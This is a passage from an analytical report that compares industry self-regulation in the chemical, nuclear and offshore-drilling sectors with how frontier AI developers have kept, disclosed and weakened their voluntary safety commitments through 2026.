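The experiment involved working factories, auditors who made their living from such reports, and actual pollution of the air and water in two large industrial areas. The main difference from Responsible Care is that these audits served a government regulator. A plant with a bad reading had broken a pollution standard, while a chemical company that fails its certification audit may only have to promise improvements.

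The auditors' tasks also differed. A second team can repeat a chimney measurement and compare the numbers, but Responsible Care's auditors judge whether a company has a working management system, and two honest auditors could disagree about that. Repeat visits would therefore be a weaker check on their work, and accuracy bonuses would be harder to award.

### Does a voluntary program weaken support for a law?

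Industry documents show that chemical companies hoped to head off regulation, but they don't show whether voluntary programs affect people's demand for it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in survey experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They gave respondents information about voluntary environmental programs and measured how it affected support for government regulation. Audubon, the bird-conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists.

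Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In their 2017 draft, however, Malhotra and colleagues reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies took part.

This gives an industry a reason to recruit every firm, but not necessarily to demand much of them. It also changes the incentive to stay out. In the earlier ten-firm example, one firm's refusal made a law only slightly more likely. If public support for regulation falls only when nearly every firm has joined, a single large company that refuses could leave the whole industry, itself included, without protection from regulation.

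Responsible Care was far from universal by that standard. But most people probably didn't know this, and the association's advertising may have led them to think the whole industry had joined.

The respondents reacted to descriptions of programs, and a company can describe a program without making the visible, lasting cuts that the theory of pre-emption assumes. The experiments therefore support the worry that a weak code can reduce demand for a law, but they don't show how people would respond after learning that members had broken their promises.

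Respondents had much less at stake than people in a real political dispute. A voter gives up nothing by answering a survey question, and an activist who says she would accept a voluntary program may change her mind when her organisation's members complain. The officials' answers come closest to a real decision, but an official who votes on a rule also hears from lobbyists, constituents and colleagues. Random assignment makes it credible that the information changed people's answers, but it is less certain that it would have changed a law.

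There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on AI companies' safety commitments. In the nearest one, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact to a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Good news about a technology can evidently weaken support for regulating it, but a claim that AI helps the environment is quite different from a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities.

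American voters also strongly prefer compulsory rules. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, 65% favoured required government review of the most capable models and 22% favoured voluntary review (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. The poll didn't test whether hearing about companies' existing commitments would shift these figures. Researchers could test this by describing the commitments to a random half of respondents and varying whether the description says every leading developer has signed them.

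## Case studies of programs backed by inspection, penalties or law

The US nuclear industry polices itself far more strictly than the chemical industry did under Responsible Care. Its inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), visits and grades every commercial nuclear plant, and supporters of self-regulation often cite it as their best example. Reactors have become more reliable since INPO began, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The evidence is better for a less famous case, the state laws that made factories write pollution-prevention plans.

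### How INPO works

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had very little effect on anyone's health, but the presidential commission that investigated it told the industry to set and police its own standards and to obey stricter federal ones. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They had previously worked largely in isolation, according to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), but now saw that one badly run plant threatened all of them.

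*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO operated in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, engineering and training. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO could match the industry's salaries because it had a budget of $99 million, nearly $1 million per reactor.

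INPO then gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives and told them every site's grade. Executives whose plants got a 4 had to explain the result on the spot. Unlike the early members of Responsible Care, these executives knew who the laggards were, and they could lend staff to struggling plants.

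Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, covers plant damage and losses from interruptions, and it charged less for sites with top grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its coverage.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down or fine their owners. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. A 1991 Government Accountability Office report, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, found that the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

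### Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to the oil-spill commission, INPO's concerns about the plant prompted the NRC to shut it down, and INPO then criticized the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. Documents from the time support only part of this account.

The fullest account is a letter about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of the plant's operator in January 1988. The operator's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate told the operator's chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The oil-spill commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom wasn't shut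 down until 15 months later. Either INPO adopted that rule later or it didn't apply it in this case.

In June 1986 the regulator, the NRC, fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors. That October INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. People interviewed later described operators playing video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, confirms that the NRC ordered the shutdown on March 31, 1987, after checking information it had received that month.

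INPO had therefore recognised bad management more than two years earlier, but Pate mentions no sleeping operators in his chronology of its visits before the shutdown. A team that visits by appointment every year or two is unlikely to catch anyone asleep on a night shift, and people who work there every day are much better placed to do so.

After the shutdown, the company blamed the operators. INPO told a committee of the board that senior management was at fault and that the recovery plan probably wouldn't bring lasting change. When INPO asked to see the files from the company's internal investigation, the company first refused and then let one INPO manager read them. In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. In a letter to the board, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to give copies of the letter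 to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

The company had not fixed the plant while it was running, despite more than two years of criticism from INPO. INPO's opinion seems to have carried much more weight once the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them.

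### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first three decades, and plants ran more efficiently. But every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. Regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island, with reforms that included a separate enforcement office within the NRC (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, 2026). Plant staff were gaining experience as well. An INPO executive gives them "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

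The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that INPO prevented any, because such accidents are rare anyway. If the United States would have averaged one every 40 years without INPO, it would still have had about a 37% chance of having none in 40 years.

Unplanned shutdowns are common enough to study. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports the claim that INPO helped, but a model has to assume how plants would have performed without INPO, because no American plant provides that comparison. Utilities also have commercial reasons to want reliability. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so preventing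 shutdowns doesn't show that INPO could get its members to pay for safety measures that bring them no profit.

If INPO published its grades, outsiders could check, for example, whether plants graded 1 go on to have fewer equipment failures than plants graded 3. INPO told the GAO that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid with inspectors, which is plausible. But the secrecy has also kept safety information from the public. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the notices would have described faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have also asked whether an industry-funded inspectorate can be impartial.

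Even if INPO worked, other industries might struggle to copy it. INPO had to persuade only a few dozen utilities, and in the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies whose prices state regulators set. A utility could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers, and it could often pass the cost of safety on to the customers it had. Chemical companies are far more numerous and compete with one another.

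### When regulators rely on the industry's inspectors

INPO's work also led the NRC to cut back one type of inspection. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to ten plants to examine how managers controlled the work. It then reduced these inspections to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar ones, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. These inspections were a small part of the NRC's work, and the GAO found no evidence that the NRC otherwise relied on INPO instead of doing its own inspections.

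One of the inspection teams visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984. The plant then suffered a series of equipment failures that the NRC had not anticipated from its reviews of management controls. For this reason, the agency later dropped these inspections. It instead examined a plant's safety equipment in detail, and looked at its management when it found something wrong. Any program that audits management systems, including Responsible Care, could miss equipment problems in the same way.

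In March 2026, Nilsen reported an internal NRC proposal for a much larger reduction in inspections, which would cut annual inspection hours by 40% but keep the inspectors stationed at plants. Camacho reports that the agency's chair has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If INPO's success depended partly on the NRC, its record can't show that it would do as well with less government inspection.

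The nuclear industry may also soon have its first companies outside INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. That July, TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Companies that don't join could free-ride on the reputation of INPO's members, and an accident at one of these companies would damage the members too.

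Electric utilities opposed federal rules on the toxic coal ash from their power stations and offered a voluntary "Action Plan" instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The oil-spill commission treats this as a warning against self-policing without government oversight, but the accident doesn't prove that a federal rule would have prevented the failure.

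### Copying INPO for offshore drilling

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig that the contractor Transocean operated on a BP well, exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in US waters. The oil-spill commission urged the industry to create its own version of INPO, with expert inspectors, and suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. It insisted that the new body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied against regulation. One industry representative said the institute's standards had fallen to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet.

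The government could make companies join, since it owns the oil under federal waters and can set conditions for drilling there. But drilling rigs were harder to inspect than nuclear plants because they move between sites, vary in design, and rely on contractors for much of the work. Executives also feared that rivals on an inspection team would learn their secrets and that cooperation might break antitrust law.

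The trade association eventually created the new body itself, as the Center for Offshore Safety. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an independent safety organisation that did no lobbying. They suggested separating the center from the association and making membership compulsory, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*. The Academies' 2023 report still found little evidence that companies were working together to improve their safety culture, according to World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking*. This result is discouraging for industry bodies run by lobbyists, but it is little evidence of how a full copy of INPO would have done, because the industry never built one.

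Government rules changed over the same period. After the spill, the Interior Department required every offshore operator to have a safety management system, a measure the trade association had resisted for years. Any improvement since then could be due to the new rule.

An older comparison suggests that national rules matter. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. British law required companies to show in advance how they would control the dangers of each installation. Regulation may not explain the whole gap, because the workforce and the type of work might also have differed.

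Worker deaths and injuries are also an unreliable guide to the risk of a disaster. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in the ten years before Deepwater Horizon. During those years an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that the company had concentrated on preventing everyday injuries and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions.

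### When the law requires a plan

Like Responsible Care, some laws require plants to write plans but set no level of performance. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, put Responsible Care in the same category as a section of the federal Clean Air Act that requires plants to plan for chemical accidents. The main difference is that plants can't opt out of the law.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws adopted by 14 states in the 1990s that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Using records from about 31,000 plants, Bennear compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at other plants. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to take steps to create less pollution in the first place.

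This comparison avoids the main problem in studies of Responsible Care, because individual firms did not choose whether to take part. But states chose whether to pass planning laws, and those that did may have tightened other policies at the same time.

Plants also report their own releases. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 can drop below the reporting threshold, and its releases of that chemical then seem to fall to zero. Reported releases can also go up or down when regulators' ability to monitor plants changes, according to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*. Even so, the study used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs and found strong evidence that the programs can affect toxic releases.

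These results seem to conflict with Responsible Care's record, since its pollution code also included planning and produced no detectable reduction in emissions. Firms may take a plan more seriously when ignoring it is illegal. The conflict may also come from a difference in the comparisons made. Bennear compared plants that had to plan with plants that didn't, while the Responsible Care studies compared members with non-members. In states with planning laws, many of those non-members also had to write plans, which would have narrowed any gap between the two groups. No study has directly compared voluntary planning with compulsory planning.

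### Which features deserve the credit?

Firms couldn't easily stay out of INPO or the programs under the state laws, and a public authority backed both. They otherwise have little in common, since INPO relies on visits, grades and insurance, while the laws relied on a document that each plant wrote for itself. The offshore center had neither compulsory membership nor independence from the industry's lobbyists, and it has shown the fewest results. These cases suggest that compulsion matters, but three are too few to establish it.

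The evidence is strongest for compulsory planning, because only the state laws had a comparison group. The evidence for INPO's inspections is its members' general improvement and the Peach Bottom case, where inspectors identified the problem but the company did little about it until the NRC stepped in. The effect of insurance premiums is unknown. They gave utilities a financial reason to want good grades, but nobody has shown that plants with higher premiums improved faster.

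INPO's records would allow a better test of peer pressure. Chief executives must explain a grade of 4 to their peers but not a 3, so a researcher with access to the grades could compare plants that narrowly received a 4 with plants that narrowly avoided one. If peer pressure works, the first group should improve more over the next two years.

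## How far AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, made their main safety promises to governments in 2023 and 2024. At the time, no law, inspectorate or penalty enforced these promises. The largest developers have since published evidence that they did much of what they promised in 2023, and most of the companies that promised a safety policy in 2024 have produced one, but outsiders can verify little of this. By mid-2026, four leading developers had also weakened their promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, which could be the most expensive promise they made.

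### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023 seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by trying to make them misbehave, which is known as red-teaming, with help from outside experts
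- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users tell whether AI produced a sound or an image
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
- prioritise research on harms to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

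The document setting out the 2023 White House AI commitments names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. An Associated Press report published by PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted the day the commitments were announced that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology.

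Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If "current" means at the time of each release, those commitments did not apply to new models from a company slightly behind its rivals. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

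AI developers made their second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework (a policy for managing severe risks) before a summit in France in early 2025.

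Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company sets its own thresholds, much as members of Responsible Care decided how far to cut their pollution.

No one is responsible for checking these commitments. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their compliance. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

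### Scoring sixteen companies

The most detailed study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024.

For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. A company earned the point for this promise if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Each company's score is the percentage of the 30 points it earned, so OpenAI's 25 points gave it 83%.

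| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The journal's abstract page gives the overall average as 52%, which fits the individual scores. The paper's text gives 53.3% in one place and 54% in another, and puts the September group at 45%. One misprinted company score could explain most of these differences.

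Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague promises. It is hard to say, for instance, how much a company must do to "advance privacy".

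The average also includes some promises that are much harder to keep than others. All 16 companies got a point for describing what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway, and another for belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitment lists, and only they had agreements giving the government's AI safety institute access to their models.

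Companies scored highest on identifying AI-made sounds and images, averaging 92%. But half of them made no audio or image models and could earn all four points without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

### Why early signatories scored higher

Wang and colleagues found that the July 2023 signatories scored far above those that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other signatories.

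These are nearly the same finding, because the forum's six members are the July signatories other than Inflection. Inflection scored no better than most of the September group, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being one of the largest developers. Those companies have more staff to write safety documents, and the commitments suited them better, since a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

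The forum might help its members keep their promises, since it publishes technical guidance on safety practices. The scoring also favoured members slightly, because companies got a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and they earned it largely through membership of the forum. That point adds about 3 percentage points to a company's score, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

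### The low score for protecting model weights

Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% matches the company scores it describes.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three points each. Anthropic was the only company that disclosed a program to catch insiders who might steal or leak its weights.

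These scores could reflect poor security, or companies may have kept quiet about good security to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security, but at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably reveal more than they do.

Throughout the study, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company, but companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The scores therefore measure disclosure, and a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one that publishes a lot.

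OpenAI's top score shows how disclosure and practice can differ. The company earned every point for red-teaming, but a whistleblower told the Washington Post that it had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. The newspaper reported that OpenAI rushed its internal testing into one week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (July 2024). This is one insider's account, but a study that relies on companies' own documents would miss such behaviour even if it were common.

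The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything, because it includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before July 2023. Its searches covered everything since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before it signed. King and Lenox were able to compare members with non-members. Researchers could make a similar comparison here by applying the 30 indicators to developers that never signed, and to all the companies' documents from 2022.

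### Promises kept on paper

Some companies did much less to keep a promise than it seemed to require. According to Transformer, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks developers' safety practices, found that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The commitment was worded so loosely that this arguably complied.

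He also said that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment. OpenAI may have widened its program by the end of 2024, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

The commitments listed self-replication among the capabilities to test for, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta told Transformer that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a first step towards self-replication. That test is relevant, but a model that is poor at breaking into computers might still be able to copy itself onto one it already controls.

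Companies can also overstate their own compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for that material under public reporting, but required more for information sharing. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

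At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access. The UK could not compel the companies to provide it. The report doesn't establish that they refused, since release schedules or negotiations over security may have caused some of the delay.

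### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a document by a certain date. In its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed 11 signatories that had published a framework, including xAI, whose framework was a draft. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that March, Nvidia had brought the total to 12.

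The other eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices, which the promise was not about. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight signatories that had broken the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

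The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that at least one developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework in June 2026. It also urges Mistral to publish a full framework.

Writing a policy is much easier than delaying a model. If 40% of signatories could miss the deadline with no formal consequence, the Seoul commitments alone give little reason to expect them to keep a harder promise. A missing framework doesn't show how carefully a company works, and some of these companies may not have been training models near the frontier, but the commitments had no exemption for that.

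### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a safety framework achieves little if the framework promises very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

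A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks could therefore be much stronger without new methods. One company might not be able to adopt every practice at once, but many of the gaps were in governance, where the remedies are familiar from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a senior executive responsible for risk.

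The wording often left companies free to do as they liked. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps, including a pause in development, and didn't make clear who would decide. A company can't break a promise to consider something, so vague wording makes compliance look better than it is. The study complements the one by Wang and colleagues, who examined whether companies had acted on their promises but not how demanding those promises were.

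Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judged a model's danger relative to what competitors had already released. Each release can then make the next one look acceptable, the kind of decline Lenox warned about in industry codes.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so a small company with a thin framework might still run careful tests. They recorded whether a commitment was present but didn't assess its quality. They also used standards from industries that have had decades to develop them, and acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a field this young.

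Some evidence suggests that companies follow their frameworks. Most frameworks are built on if-then commitments, which require a company to add certain protections if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that treated its framework purely as publicity would have little reason to volunteer this. The announcements don't show whether the protections that followed were adequate, and outsiders would need independent tests to judge that.

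### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risks, publishes a regular report card on developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to June 3. The table shows each company's overall result, on a scale where an A is worth 4, and its grade for safety frameworks.

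| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C− |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− (0.88) | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− (0.87) | D− |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F |

The index includes two companies that never made the Seoul commitments, though it wasn't designed to test those commitments. Signatories hold the top five places and last place. The closest comparison is between two Chinese developers: Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Their scores are practically identical. Two non-signatories are too few to show much about the effect of signing, but the results do suggest that a signature is a poor guide to a company's score.

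Four of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, from December 2025, received lower grades this time, and only Meta improved. The companies' conduct may not fully explain these changes, because the institute has altered its list of indicators over time and reviewers decide how much weight to give each one.

The grades also depend partly on whether companies cooperate. The institute sent every company a survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those four companies ranked lowest. Companies that neglect safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, or the four may have missed out on credit for safety work they had not made public.

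Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. This objection is a fair reason to question some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks a full framework, since the company was already releasing open models when it agreed in Seoul to publish one.

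Axios also points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI. Their belief that current safety work is inadequate probably lowered every company's grade, particularly for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. It would affect the companies' ranking less. The institute's report that companies have weakened their promises depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

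### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels and required stronger protections at each higher level. Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more powerful models but could not yet protect them as the policy required.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment with a conditional promise. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' frameworks, reproduces both versions. In the new one, Anthropic says it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead".

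If every developer adopted the new condition, at most one would have to stop for a dangerous model at any time, because at most one could actually have a significant lead. In a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners, none of them would have to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it wanted commitments that were more realistic for a company acting alone, and difficult "but still achievable in the current environment". It said it would continue to describe the risks that the whole industry needs to address together.

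The earlier ten-firm example, in which a firm didn't benefit from acting alone, gives this argument some support. A developer that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and researchers, and the world may get the dangerous technology only slightly later, possibly from a less careful company. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause in those circumstances, removing the promise was more honest than keeping it and breaking it later.

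However, Anthropic could have foreseen competitors just as easily when it made the original promise. The pledge was valuable because it committed the company to stop even when stopping was against its interests. If a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes inconvenient, outsiders have less reason to rely on its other promises, including the new one.

It is debatable whether the change breaks the Seoul commitments. They allow companies to revise their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did. But signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their own thresholds, with no exception for a company that has lost its lead. A signatory that relied on such an exception to release a model above its thresholds would, on a plain reading, be breaking the promise.

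According to *Silent Revision*, Anthropic's revision also removed a commitment about deleting model weights. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned removing firm unilateral commitments in general but not this one, so a reader would have had to compare the two versions to notice.

### Weaker promises at other developers

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or withdrawn pledges to stop unilaterally as their models approached a danger threshold, and that some companies had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

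Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further, saying companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text contains no such plan, and a company that drops a promise to stop may still decide to stop.

Competition is the obvious explanation for the retreat, but more capable models may also have contributed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates several systems of AI governance, argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. The conditions about competitors fit the competitive explanation. In 2025, companies also began to report that they couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in their new models. A promise to stop doesn't restrict a company while its models are far below the threshold, so companies might have reconsidered the promise once their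 models came closer, even without pressure from rivals.

Some revisions may be improvements. A developer that learns a test is useless should replace it, and Google DeepMind's updated framework covers more risks than before, including manipulation and the company's internal use of its own models. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies publish a list of changes with a reason for each. Even comparing two versions of a policy can mislead, because a company may have moved a commitment to another document.

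### Holding back a model

Companies sometimes act more cautiously than their commitments require. In early April 2026, weeks after dropping its unconditional pledge, Anthropic released its most powerful model, Mythos, to only a handful of trusted organisations. It limited the release because the model could expose security flaws to people who would exploit them, according to an Agence France-Presse report published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

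Limiting the release is stronger evidence of caution than a published policy, because it meant giving up sales to everyone else, at least for a time. It also shows that changes in the wording of a policy do not always predict behaviour.

But the decision didn't test the promise that Anthropic had withdrawn, because the company had already trained the model and was supplying it to selected users. The promise would have mattered most if Anthropic had lacked the protections its policy required while a rival was about to overtake it. Self-interest could also explain much of the caution, because a developer whose product helped criminals break into hospitals or banks would face lawsuits and public anger. That motive is weaker when the harm would be hard to trace to the developer.

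Anthropic's restriction on Mythos was voluntary only at first. By June 12 the US government had barred the company from releasing the model to foreigners on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on June 30. Anthropic could not have sold Mythos freely abroad during those weeks, so only its conduct before the ban is evidence of self-restraint.

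## What the chemical evidence implies for AI commitments

AI developers have more reason than chemical companies to protect a shared reputation, because there are few of them. But they can hide a broken promise more easily and gain more by breaking it, so shirking is probably at least as likely as it was under Responsible Care. This is an inference, since the chemical studies did not cover AI developers. In narrower comparisons, Barnett and King discuss chemicals alongside nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues judge AI safety frameworks by standards taken partly from the nuclear industry.

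### How the two industries differ

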